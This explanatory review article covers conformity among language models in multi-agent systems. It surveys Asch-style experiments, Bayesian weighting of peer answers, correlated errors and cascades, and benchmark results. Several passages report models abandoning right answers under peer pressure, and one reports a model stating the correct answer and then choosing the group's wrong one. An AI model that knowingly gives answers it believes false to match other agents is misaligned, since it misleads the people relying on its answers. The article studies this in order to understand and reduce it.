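# Conformity and peer influence among language models: how trust, self-confidence and misinformation shape their answers

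## What is conformity between language models, and how is it measured?

Conformity between language models is the tendency of a model to replace its own answer with the one that other models have given. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow a given text, called the prompt. When the prompt contains other models' answers, those answers can change the model's own. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked a model to name the oldest college in Cambridge, and it correctly answered Peterhouse. When they asked again in a conversation whose other participants had all said King's College without giving a reason, the model also said King's College.

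In a multi-agent system, several models, or several copies of one model, work on a task by passing text to each other. Each model or copy is called an agent. In a debate, agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and reasons, and answer again. In draft and review, one agent writes, another comments, and the writer revises with the comments in its prompt. In a panel of judges, several agents grade a piece of work, and later graders may see earlier verdicts. Designers hope that agents will catch each other's errors, but an agent that reads a peer's answer before settling on its own can pick up an error as well as a correction. To measure how often each happens, researchers vary what the peers say and observe how one agent, the subject model, responds.

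### From Asch's lines to a prompt

These experiments are modeled on those of the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s showed groups of people a line and asked which of three other lines had the same length. Only one person in each group was a real subject. The others were working with the experimenter, and they answered first, all naming the same wrong line on most trials. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, point out that it mattered that the task was easy. Because people judge lines well, a wrong answer that matched the group's was hard to attribute to anything but the group's influence. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, put conformity in Asch's studies at about 32%, falling to 5.5% when one other group member gave the right answer.

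Researchers have adapted the experiment to language models fairly directly. Soffer's team wrote out the line task as text and used it as one of nine tests. Most other researchers use exam questions instead of lines and a short dialogue instead of confederates. Zhu and colleagues also draw on the psychologist Richard Crutchfield, who showed the confederates' choices on a screen so that no glance or tone of voice could sway the subject. In their simplest condition, each peer gives only an answer.

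The explanation for human conformity is harder to apply to language models. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons why a person might go along with a group. Under informational influence, people treat the others' answers as evidence about what is true, while under normative influence they go along to fit in or avoid a quarrel. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, add that informational influence may alter what a person privately believes, while normative influence shows more when other people are watching.

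Informational influence has an obvious counterpart in language models. If four assistants answer A, that is some evidence for A, and a model can use it when producing its own answer. Normative influence seems to require something to lose, such as standing or company, and a model that answers one question in a fresh session has no continuing relationship with the group. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou therefore hold that social pressure has no meaningful analogue in language models.

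There is some evidence on the other side. Bito and colleagues told each of six models that it privately preferred one fruit, say an apple, for decorating a room, that the people it had consulted preferred a banana, and that the group would now vote. They varied only one sentence, which made the ballot either secret or open, with names and votes visible to everyone. Although this sentence gave no information about the fruit, four of the six models sided with their peers more often when the ballot was open. A fifth, GPT-5.1, hardly reacted to the open ballot but did react when the prompt mentioned a performance review.

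*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) studies the same question with trials in which a model's private evidence and the public evidence exactly cancel out. A model that used its peers only as evidence should then be indifferent between the two. In an investment task, the models followed their private information more than half the time, but in a legal scenario with more uncertainty they leaned towards the public information. The paper treats this pattern as preliminary.

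So models do respond to the social situation that a prompt describes, but it is unclear whether anything like a wish to belong causes the response. Human writing contains many scenes in which people vote differently when others watch, and a model trained on that writing may be continuing the scene. Since a changed answer does not show which kind of influence produced it, most researchers define conformity by the change alone and make no claim about motive.

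### The two-pass experiment

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, ran a version of the standard experiment on 23 models with public weights. They first asked each model the questions without mentioning anyone else's answers. They then asked again, adding a short passage between the question and the request for an answer. The passage reported that four other AI assistants had already replied, with one line for each, such as "The answer is A." All four named the same wrong option if the model had been right the first time, and the right option if it had been wrong. On multiple-choice questions the model had to reply with a single letter, which the researchers compared with its first answer.

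Some experimenters use only half of this design. In their tests on factual questions, Zhu and colleagues keep only the questions that the model first answered correctly, because a wrong first answer could be either a memorised falsehood or something the model made up. This gives a cleaner measure of how often peers overturn right answers, but it doesn't show how often they correct wrong ones.

This basic design leaves several choices open, and they affect the results more than one might expect. One is whether the model can see its own first answer in the second pass. In Hussain and Nielbo's prompt it cannot, so it answers afresh with four opinions in view rather than reconsidering its answer. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) leaves the first answer in the chat history, and *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tests both arrangements. In that study, the small model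 Qwen3.5-4B conformed to three unanimous peers on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer, and on 89% when it saw only a note that it had submitted one. This result covers one small model and one kind of factual question, so the size of the difference elsewhere is uncertain, but a conformity rate is hard to interpret without knowing which prompt produced it.

Models also change their answers for reasons unrelated to a majority. In one condition, Qu and colleagues had all six peers say they were unsure, without naming an option, and the four models tested still changed 25.3% of their answers. A raw count of changes therefore overstates conformity, so a study needs a baseline. Qu's team compares a unanimous group with a divided one, in which three peers give the right answer and the other three each give a different wrong one. Zhu's team uses peers who answer at random. Adding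 more of these peers made little difference to the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, whereas adding peers who agreed on a wrong answer lowered it markedly. Hussain and Nielbo have no such neutral condition and instead look at which option the models switch to. Most of the changed answers move to the option the peers named.

A model that guesses among four options will also sometimes guess right, and the question then counts as one it knew. If the model later changes that answer under pressure, it isn't quite abandoning something it knew. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that lucky guesses make up roughly 12% of the right answers on MMLU and as much as 57% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

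A model usually draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so its answer can change between trials even without peers. Hussain and Nielbo avoid this by having the model always take its most probable word. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou instead use repeated trials, which can reveal changes that a single answer would hide. They give a model a sentence with a gap and a few candidate words, then ask it to choose a hundred times without peers and a hundred times with each size of group. The "conformity shift" is the difference in how often the model picks the peers' word. If it picks a word in 10 of 100 trials alone and in 50 of 100 after all the peers have picked it, the shift is 40 points. Several words can fit the gap, so the shift measures a change in choice, not error. Across six current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, ten peers moved the choice by 49 points on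 average towards a word that the model sometimes wrote without peers, but did not move it towards a word far in meaning from the model's favourite.

### Scripted and live peers

In most of these experiments, the other assistants are "scripted" peers, meaning the experimenter invents them and writes their answers. Peers are "live" when models produce the answers during the run.

A script puts every subject model under the same kind of pressure and lets the experimenter change one thing at a time, such as the number of peers or one peer's vote. If the subject model's answers then differ, the change in the script is the likely cause. However, scripted tests don't measure how often the situation would arise. Four peers agreeing on one wrong option while only the subject model has the right answer may be common in some systems and rare in others. Scripted peers also tend to give brief answers,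 while live peers usually include reasons.

Experiments with live peers show how a given group affects its members' accuracy, including how often they are wrong together, but make it harder to tell why a model changed its answer. A model that adopts a peer's answer may have found the argument good or gone along with the number of peers who gave it. It may also have reached the same answer on a second try, since models with similar training make similar mistakes. Hussain and Nielbo acknowledge trading naturalism for control, and they cite earlier work by Baltaji and colleagues, who saw the same kind of yielding in live collaboration. Ni and Zou used scripts for their main tests and a free debate as a check. Results from scripted tests are best read as evidence of how readily a model changes its answer under stated conditions, not of the rate at which errors spread in a working system.

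### One set of terms for several sets of names

Four quantities cover most of what the literature reports. A harmful revision is a change from a right answer to a wrong one after the model has seen its peers' answers, and a beneficial revision is a change from wrong to right. Resistance, R, is the share of initially right answers that the model keeps. Receptivity, U, is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects. The U stands for "utility", the term used in the KAIROS benchmark from *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025). The harmful revision rate is 1 − R, and the beneficial revision rate is U.

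The terms used to measure conformity overlap. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025), which introduced the benchmark BenchForm, uses "conformity rate" both for how often wrong peers lead a model to abandon a right answer and for how often right peers lead it to correct a wrong one. A high rate is therefore bad in the first case and possibly good in the second.

| Quantity | What it counts | Names in the papers |
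|---|---|---|
| Resistance, R | Initially right answers that stay right | "Resistance" in Hussain and Nielbo and Song and colleagues; "level of resistance" in Zhu and colleagues, for factual questions |
| Harmful revision rate, 1 − R | Initially right answers that turn wrong | "Harmful revision rate" in Qu and colleagues; "conformity rate" under wrong guidance in Weng and colleagues |
| Receptivity, U | Initially wrong answers that turn right | "Receptivity" in Hussain and Nielbo; "utility" in Song and colleagues; "beneficial revision rate" in Qu and colleagues; "conformity rate" under correct guidance in Weng and colleagues |
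| Conformity to a wrong answer | Switches to the particular wrong option that the peers named | "Conformity" in Hussain and Nielbo and Soffer and colleagues; "level of conformity" in Zhu and colleagues |

Conformity to a wrong answer is slightly narrower than harmful revision, because a model under pressure sometimes switches to a third option or declines to answer. In Hussain and Nielbo's data, such cases make up 2% to 9% of the questions the model initially got right. Weng and colleagues also report an "independence rate", the share of initially right answers that a model keeps both when peers with a good record give wrong answers and when peers with a bad record give right ones.

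Even when two papers share a definition, their numbers may not be comparable. Hussain and Nielbo measure receptivity with four peers who all give the right answer. In Song and colleagues' setup, some peers are right, some repeat the model's own mistake and some propose a new one. The same model would very probably score lower in the second setup because it receives fewer corrections.

### Accuracy after contact

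Resistance and receptivity combine into the figure that a designer cares about most, the model's accuracy once it has seen its peers. Let p be the share of questions that the model answers correctly alone. Of these it keeps a share R, which contributes pR. It was wrong on the remaining 1 − p and corrects a share U of them, which contributes (1 − p)U. Accuracy after contact is the sum:

A' = pR + (1 − p)U

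For example, a model with p = 0.70, R = 0.75 and U = 0.40 would keep 52.5 right answers out of 100 questions and gain 12, so A' = 0.645. Consulting its peers would lower its accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, despite correcting two in five of its mistakes. Song and colleagues call the change relative to starting accuracy "robustness", which here would be −7.9%.

A stronger model might have p = 0.90, R = 0.90 and U = 0.50. It is much easier to correct than to mislead, because right peers correct half of its errors while wrong peers overturn only a tenth of its right answers. Its accuracy still falls by 4 points, to A' = 0.81 + 0.05 = 0.86. Out of 100 questions, it loses 9 of its 90 right answers and corrects 5 of its 10 errors. The more accurate a model is on its own, the more right answers it can lose and the fewer errors it can correct. Contact with peers raises accuracy only if (1 − p)U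 is larger than p(1 − R), which for this model requires U to exceed 0.90.

R and U are measured on different sets of questions, so comparing them directly can mislead. Qu and colleagues note that the questions a model first got wrong are probably harder than those it first got right. A low U may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than stubbornness.

A' should also not be read as a property of the model because both R and U depend on how often the peers are right, which the experimenter decides in a scripted experiment. If wrong peers produced the R and right peers the U in the example above, the loss to 0.645 applies to a group that is wrong whenever the model is right and right whenever it is wrong. Suppose instead that the peers are unanimous and are right on a share q of all questions, whatever the model first answered. Suppose also that the model keeps every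 right answer its peers confirm and never finds the right answer when its peers are wrong, but still keeps 75% of its right answers against wrong peers and accepts 40% of corrections. Then R = q + 0.75(1 − q) and U = 0.40q, and with p = 0.70 the formula reduces to A' = 0.525 + 0.295q. With no change in the model, accuracy falls to about 0.67 if the peers are right half the time and rises to 0.76 if they are right 80% of the time. The break-even point is near q = 0.59.

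The benchmarks set the share of correct peers in different ways. In BenchForm's simplest conditions, all six peers are right or all six are wrong. In KAIROS, each peer is equally likely to repeat the model's own answer, to give a plausible wrong alternative, or to give the least plausible wrong option if the model was right and the correct answer if the model was wrong. A peer is therefore right about one time in three, whether or not the model was. Live copies of a model with 70% accuracy would be right about 70% of the time, so a fall in accuracy under KAIROS partly reflects scripted peers that are wrong more often than such copies would be.

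## When should a model change its answer because of its peers?

A model that abandons a right answer loses a point on the test, but it may still have responded sensibly to its prompt, because other agents' answers are evidence and evidence sometimes misleads. Switching answers is an error of judgment only if the peers' answers were weak evidence and the model could have known this. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to work out how strong that evidence was.

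### The weight of one answer

Suppose a question has K options and a peer answers such questions correctly with probability q. Suppose also that the peer's errors fall evenly on the wrong options. If B is right, the peer names B with probability q. If another option is right, the peer errs with probability 1 − q, and one in K − 1 of those errors lands on B. A peer that names B therefore multiplies the odds of B against any other option by

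q / [(1 − q)/(K − 1)]

With four options and q = 0.7, this is 0.7/0.1 = 7.

If a model assigns 80% probability to A and splits the rest equally among B, C and D, its initial odds are 12 to 1 for A over B. Each independent peer that answers B multiplies the odds of B over A by 7.

| Peers naming B | Odds, A to B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
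| One | 12 to 7 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Two, independent | 12 to 49 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Two, the second copying the first | 12 to 7 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Four, independent | 12 to 2,401 | 0.005 | 0.99 |

If one peer disagrees, the model should become less sure but keep its answer. If two independent peers disagree, it should switch. To keep answering A against four peers, as in Hussain and Nielbo's test, the model would have to be about 99.9% sure of A. A perfectly rational model with ordinary confidence would therefore switch almost every time in such a test.

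The calculation depends on q, which the prompt often leaves out. A model told only that "other AI assistants" have replied might reasonably guess that they are about as accurate as it is, but it should use any better information it has. A peer that guesses at random among four options gets a factor of 1, which changes nothing. A peer that is right only 10% of the time gets a factor of one third, so B becomes less likely when that peer names it.

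### Copies count once

Multiplying 7 by 7 is valid only if the second peer arrived at B independently. If it repeated the first peer's answer, it would have said B whether or not B was right, so its answer adds no evidence and the model should stay with A.

A model often can't determine whether the second peer copied the first or answered independently. Let c be the chance that the second peer copied. The second peer's answer then multiplies the odds of B over A by [c + 0.7(1 − c)] / [c + 0.1(1 − c)], which is 7 when c is zero but only about 1.5 when c is one half. Once c passes roughly 43%, two peers agreeing on B is no longer enough reason to switch from A.

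An error can mislead a group of people more when several members see the same one. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) had 600 people in groups of four estimate a temperature over 25 rounds while seeing each other's estimates. In some groups, the researchers distorted those estimates separately for each reader. In others, they distorted an estimate before storing it, so that several readers could see the same error. The groups with stored errors spent more rounds clustered around a wrong value, although their members followed peers no more strongly. GPT agents in a matched experiment lost confidence when the estimates were noisy, but stored errors did not make them spend more rounds clustered around a wrong value.

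### What a majority is worth

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters choose independently between two options, each with the same chance p of being right. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. With p = 0.7, at least three of five voters are right about 84% of the time, and a majority of eleven voters is right about 92% of the time.

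Real voters share training, methods and blind spots. *Odds Law* (2026) distinguishes two possible effects of this. If shared factors make some questions harder than others but each voter still has a better than even chance on every question, the majority still converges on the truth, only more slowly. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right on some questions, the majority gets those questions wrong, and adding voters makes this more certain.

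For example, suppose each voter is right 80% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Average accuracy is still 70%, but five voters now reach the right verdict about 79% of the time instead of 84%, and even a very large group does so only about 80% of the time.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option. Among 71 models on four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with one third if wrong answers were random. Among 349 models on questions with mostly ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if wrong answers were random. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors,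 and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Later work finds the same pattern in much stronger models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The 7.7 figure is uncertain because each judge made so few errors, but their errors were clearly more correlated (0.56 on average) than those of smaller open models.

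Researchers often convert such a correlation into an effective number of votes. If n voters have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as those of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, which had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their error correlation of 0.39 made them worth about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, where a simulation with independent voters of the same quality predicted about 94%. Unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time, so they still meant something, but far less than nine separate opinions should.

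Choosing models from different developers only partly prevents shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between judges from one provider and judges from several. Copies of a single model share the most errors. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) sampled each of 28 models repeatedly on four checking tasks. They found that the repeated votes were nearly identical and that taking the majority of three brought almost no gain.

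Some of this agreement may come from flaws in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes questions on which all or nearly all of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and attributes such agreement to flawed questions. As models improve, these questions probably make up a larger share of their remaining errors, which could exaggerate the correlation among the best models. Kohli's answer key is also a majority vote of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed.

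A majority's answer can still be worth adopting when models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and found that when several missed a question, they mostly chose the same wrong option. The majority was right on 84% of questions, below the best single model at 91% and far below what it would have scored if the models' errors had been independent. But the average model was right on only about 75%, so a typical model would have done better by adopting the majority's answer.

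To apply these measurements to the worked example, suppose two peers are each right 70% of the time, their errors correlate at 0.39, and they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both err. Their agreement on B then multiplies the odds of B by about 17 instead of 49. The model should still switch to B, but it should assign B a probability of about 0.54 rather than 0.78. The figures come from different tasks, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that agreement between ordinary language models deserves much less weight than the simple calculation gives it.

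### How sensible agents can lock a group into error

Even agents with independent evidence can end up repeating one another. Economists call this an informational cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines it as a situation in which a person's action no longer depends on their private information.

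Three agents are enough to show the effect in their model. Options A and B are equally likely to be right at the start, and A is the right one. Each agent has private evidence that points to the right option 70% of the time, and it sees earlier agents' answers but not their evidence.

1. The first agent's evidence happens to point to B, so it answers B.
2. The second agent's evidence also points to B, so it answers B. Had its evidence pointed to A, the two pieces would have cancelled out and it would have tossed a coin.
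3. The third agent's evidence points to A. The first answer cancels that out. The second answer is weaker evidence, because it might have come from a coin toss, but it still favours B slightly. The third agent answers B, with a confidence of only 57%.

The third agent would have answered B whatever its own evidence was, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its answer. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, as is every later agent. The answers never reveal most of the group's evidence, even though no agent has reasoned badly.

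With evidence of this quality, the formulas in Bikhchandani and colleagues give a 19.5% chance of a wrong cascade after two agents and about 25% in the long run. Five agents who answered privately and then voted would be wrong only 16% of the time, so they can do better than a thousand agents who answer in turn and see the earlier answers.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, uses the term "herd externality" for the harm each follower does to those behind them. In his example, 99 of 100 diners have private evidence for restaurant B, but all 100 go to A because A was slightly favoured beforehand and the one diner with evidence for A chose first. He shows that people who did not yet know their place in the line might agree to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. In the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, showing people the evidence itself also works, because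 a long enough run of contrary evidence then changes the group's choice.

The theory fits language models best when they have different documents or come from different developers, because copies of one model reading the same prompt have little private evidence to lose by following each other.

### A signal that one can ignore

In the cascade, each late agent is right about 75% of the time, compared with 70% on its own evidence, so watching others helps the individual even though it harms the group. This agrees with a principle from the theory of information that an extra signal cannot hurt a decision-maker who is free to ignore it. Ignoring every message gives the same results as receiving none, so the best way of using the messages must do at least as well. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the principle to David Blackwell and Ronald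 Howard and calls the freedom to ignore a signal "free disposal".

The principle holds on average over all the messages an agent might receive. A particular wrong message can still mislead a rational agent, as in the worked example, where two peers happen to be wrong and overturn the right answer. The principle also assumes that the agent knows how reliable the messages are. An agent that mistakes unreliable peers for reliable ones can become less accurate even if it reasons correctly from its beliefs.

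Both conditions matter when interpreting experiments. Gong and colleagues gave one model's answer to a second model that had its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or the layout of a database. Correct messages raised the second model's accuracy and wrong ones lowered it. Gong and colleagues treat the loss as a sign that free disposal fails, but even a rational receiver would lose accuracy on the wrong messages alone. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, which does not clearly violate the principle but does suggest a missed opportunity, since a receiver that relied on the message only where its own evidence was weak should have gained accuracy overall.

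### What would count as a mistake

A model can therefore conform often and still reason well, or conform rarely because it is too reluctant to change its answer. A better way to detect mistakes is to change the information the model has about its peers and check whether its answer changes as it should.

Following peers whom the prompt shows to be unreliable would be a clear mistake. A model that adopts answers as readily from peers who are usually wrong as from peers who are usually right is not weighing those answers as evidence. Bayes' rule also cannot justify changing an answer when the peers supply no evidence for any option, as when Qu and colleagues' six peers all said they were unsure.

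A model would also be mistaken to count copied answers as independent evidence. An experimenter could test for this by telling the model that four peers all took their answer from the same source, then comparing its response with its responses to one peer and to four independent peers. The four copied answers should move the model no further than one peer's answer does.

A model can also go wrong by setting aside decisive evidence of its own. In the four-option example, a single peer who is right 70% of the time should overturn only an answer that the model holds with less than 70% confidence. If a passage in the prompt settles the question, one contrary message should not change the model's answer. Gong and colleagues come close to testing this by counting cases in which a model answers correctly from its evidence alone and then adopts the other model's wrong answer. However, they count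 a model as able to solve a question if it answers correctly in two out of three runs, so in some of these cases it may have been less sure than its first answer suggests.

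## How often do peers overturn right answers, and how often do they correct wrong ones?

The first systematic measurements date from 2024 and 2025 and cover models that newer ones have since replaced. Zhu and colleagues tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On six sets of questions, each model answered after one to nine peers had all given the same answer. As the number of peers grew, the models kept fewer of their own answers and repeated the peers' answer more often. This happened on exam questions, trivia, counting problems and political opinions, where no answer is right. On trivia and counting, many final answers matched neither the correct answer nor the peers' answer. Versions trained further to follow instructions yielded less than the raw versions, though two of the four models yielded little to begin with.

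Weng and colleagues then measured both directions with BenchForm, whose 3,299 multiple-choice questions test logic and the understanding of language.

| Model | Right answers lost to six wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected by six right peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 56.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 61.1% | 70.9% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 35.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.3% | 32.3% |
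| Llama3.1-70B | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 29.0% |

Six of these seven models were more likely to correct a wrong answer when their peers were right than to give up a right answer when their peers were wrong. But results for the same model can differ greatly between studies. Qwen2-7B gave up nearly all its right answers in BenchForm, yet was one of the two more resistant models in Zhu and colleagues' tests on MMLU.

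### From one wrong peer to four

Hussain and Nielbo provide the broadest measurements so far. They tested 23 open-weight models from 19 families, released between 2023 and 2026, with 14 to 70 billion parameters. They switched off any reasoning mode, so nearly all the models had to answer immediately. They used 14,042 questions from MMLU, 427 from GPQA and 4,326 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without answer options.

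They raised the pressure in steps, from one wrong peer to three wrong peers with one right dissenter, then to four wrong peers. The first three rows below show how many initially right answers switched to the peers' wrong answer. The last row shows how many initially wrong answers the model corrected when all four peers were right.

| | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
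| Three wrong peers, one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four right peers (errors corrected) | 59.1% | 70.0% | 95.1% |

When four wrong peers made a model abandon a right answer, the new answer matched theirs 84% of the time on MMLU and 89% on GPQA. On SimpleQA, where the model had to write the answer itself, it copied the peers' wording exactly in 88% of these cases. If the longer prompt alone had caused the changes, the new answers would have varied more.

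The models lost a larger share of their correct answers on SimpleQA than on MMLU, but fewer correct answers per 100 questions. On SimpleQA they answered only 9.4% of the questions correctly on their own and lost 71% of those, or about 7 answers per 100 questions. On MMLU they were right on roughly three quarters of the questions and lost 22.8% of those, or about 17 per 100.

The rates also differ widely between models. Four wrong peers overturned 1.8% of the right MMLU answers of Yi-1.5-34B-Chat and 83.7% of those of DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat. Because models vary so much, the average of 22.8% has a wide 95% interval, from 15.0% to 32.2%. A low rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat lost 63% of its right answers on SimpleQA. Newer models vary too. Of two released in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lost 3.4% of its right answers on MMLU and 23.9% on GPQA, while IBM's Granite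 4.1 lost 21.5% and 76.0%.

### Lucky guesses and hard subjects

Some of the lost answers were only lucky guesses, and a model that has guessed has no reason to prefer its own answer to a peer's. Hussain and Nielbo therefore separated the right answers that a model kept against one wrong peer from those it gave up, and compared how often four wrong peers overturned each group. On MMLU, four peers overturned 14.7% of the answers that had survived one peer and 73.4% of the rest. On GPQA, the figures were 34.4% and 84.0%. Guessing explains part of the overall rate, but models also abandon answers that they held firmly enough to resist one peer.

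This check separates guesses from knowledge only imperfectly. It removes some answers that the model knew but held with little confidence, which makes the remaining answers seem harder to overturn than known answers in general. On GPQA, it probably also leaves in many guesses. One wrong peer overturned only 36.5% of the right answers, but by the earlier estimate, as many as 57% of the right answers may have been guesses.

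Models also yield more in subjects they know less well. Hussain and Nielbo averaged the 23 models' results for each of MMLU's 57 subjects and found a correlation of −0.92 between accuracy and conformity. Zhu and colleagues found −0.777 on the same subjects for a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Guessing must contribute to this pattern, since a larger share of the right answers in a hard subject are lucky. But a similar pattern appears on SimpleQA, where lucky guesses should be rare. Models gave up 77.5% of their right answers when the answer was a number and 59.8% when it was a person's name.

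The models yielded more on harder questions and accepted corrections most readily where they knew least (last row of the table), as one would expect if they weighed their peers' answers against their own knowledge. On MMLU they if anything yielded too little, judged by the earlier worked example, in which four independent peers should overturn almost any answer. They kept about three quarters of their right answers when four peers disagreed, and rejected about two fifths of the corrections. That could still be sensible if they treated the four peers as likely to share mistakes, but the experiment does not show whether they did.

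### Closed models of 2026

Hussain and Nielbo tested only models with public weights. The main evidence on the leading closed models comes from Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, who gave six of them a gap-filling test of ten sentences. One other participant moved the models' choices by an average of 22 percentage points towards a word that they sometimes wrote without peers. The shift grew up to five participants and barely changed between five and ten. With ten participants, it ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

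GPT-6 Sol was asked to fill the blank in a sentence about hikers who climb a mountain because they have heard of a "______ view at the top". Its options were "breathtaking", "spectacular" and two unsuitable words. When it answered alone, it never chose "spectacular" in a hundred trials. It chose "spectacular" 9 times after one participant had done so, and 99 times after two had. Occasionally, a model became less likely to choose a word after others had chosen it. One of the six models described a gallery as "deserted" in 43% of trials when it answered alone, but in only 2% after five participants had chosen that word.

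More than one word can be right in this experiment, since a view can be spectacular as well as breathtaking. The closest thing to a wrong answer is a word with a very different meaning, such as "obstructed". When a model had never written a word by itself, ten participants moved its choice towards that word by 30 points if the meaning was very close to the model's favourite and by 24 points if it was somewhat similar. So the six models readily followed a group from one acceptable answer to another but, as noted earlier, not to a plainly unsuitable one. The experiment used ten easy sentences, so it cannot show what these models do on a hard question, where a wrong answer may look as plausible as the right one.

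Asch's original task has a correct answer, but Soffer and colleagues, who drew the lines as rows of equals signs, point out that language models cannot see the lines as people do. A researcher therefore has to test separately how well a model judges them. Models have probably also read about Asch's famous experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) compares prompts that name the experiment with prompts that do not. Naming it made no difference to two Llama models, but gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, conformed only when the prompt named it. In the transcripts, the model stated which line was correct and then said it would follow the group. That looks more like acting out a known experiment than being misled by peers, so conformity on the line task may be a poor guide to how a model would behave in ordinary work.

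### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

BenchForm's figures suggest that models accept corrections more easily than errors. Qu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters on 2,500 questions from seven datasets. Each model saw answers from six peers who were all wrong, all right, or split three to three, with the wrong answers scattered.

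| Model | Right answers lost: split group, then six wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected: split group, then six right peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1%, then 95.5% | 55.6%, then 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8%, then 79.6% | 44.0%, then 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7%, then 61.3% | 24.4%, then 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5%, then 18.4% | 3.2%, then 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6%, then 62.9% | 32.7%, then 51.5% |

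On average, six wrong peers raised harmful revision by 47.3 points over the split group, while six right peers raised beneficial revision by 18.8 points. This difference is the main evidence for the claim, but it depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

The split group already favors the right answer, which leads each wrong option by two votes. Making all six peers right increases that lead by four votes, to six, while making all six wrong shifts it by eight, leaving the right answer six votes behind. A model that gave every vote the same weight would therefore respond more strongly to the wrong peers. Six undecided peers would have been a more neutral baseline, but the paper gives only the overall share of changed answers for that condition, not how many changes helped or harmed.

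Qwen2.5-7B yielded to its peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong. Yet its harmful revisions rose by 91 points and its beneficial ones by only 43, because it had already corrected more than half of its errors in the baseline condition, where the group was split. In Mistral-7B, beneficial revisions rose more than harmful ones, by 15.5 points compared with 9.6.

Even without accounting for the baseline, unanimous wrong peers overturned right answers more often than unanimous right peers corrected wrong ones in three of the four models. Part of this difference may come from chance, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer that changes at random on a four-option question becomes right only one time in three. Such stray changes were common, with 19.9% of initially wrong answers moving to a different wrong option even when all six peers gave the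 right answer.

Qu and colleagues suggest that peers who give no reasons may make a model doubt a right answer without helping it solve a problem it had failed. They also suggest that the questions it first got wrong were harder. Hussain and Nielbo's results cast some doubt on the role of difficulty, because their models, whose peers also gave no reasons, accepted corrections more often on the harder datasets.

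Whether peers help in the end depends on how often they are right. Suppose the peers are unanimous and exactly as accurate as the subject model. Then the questions on which only the model is right are as common as those on which only the peers are right. Call the share of each kind d. The model loses a share 1 − R of its right answers on the first kind and corrects a share U of its errors on the second, so its accuracy changes by

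d[U − (1 − R)]

Here R is the rate measured with unanimously wrong peers, and U is the rate measured with unanimously right ones. As in the earlier example, the model keeps every right answer its peers confirm and never corrects a wrong answer when its peers are also wrong. Consulting equally accurate peers then helps if U is larger than 1 − R, that is, if the model is easier to correct than to mislead.

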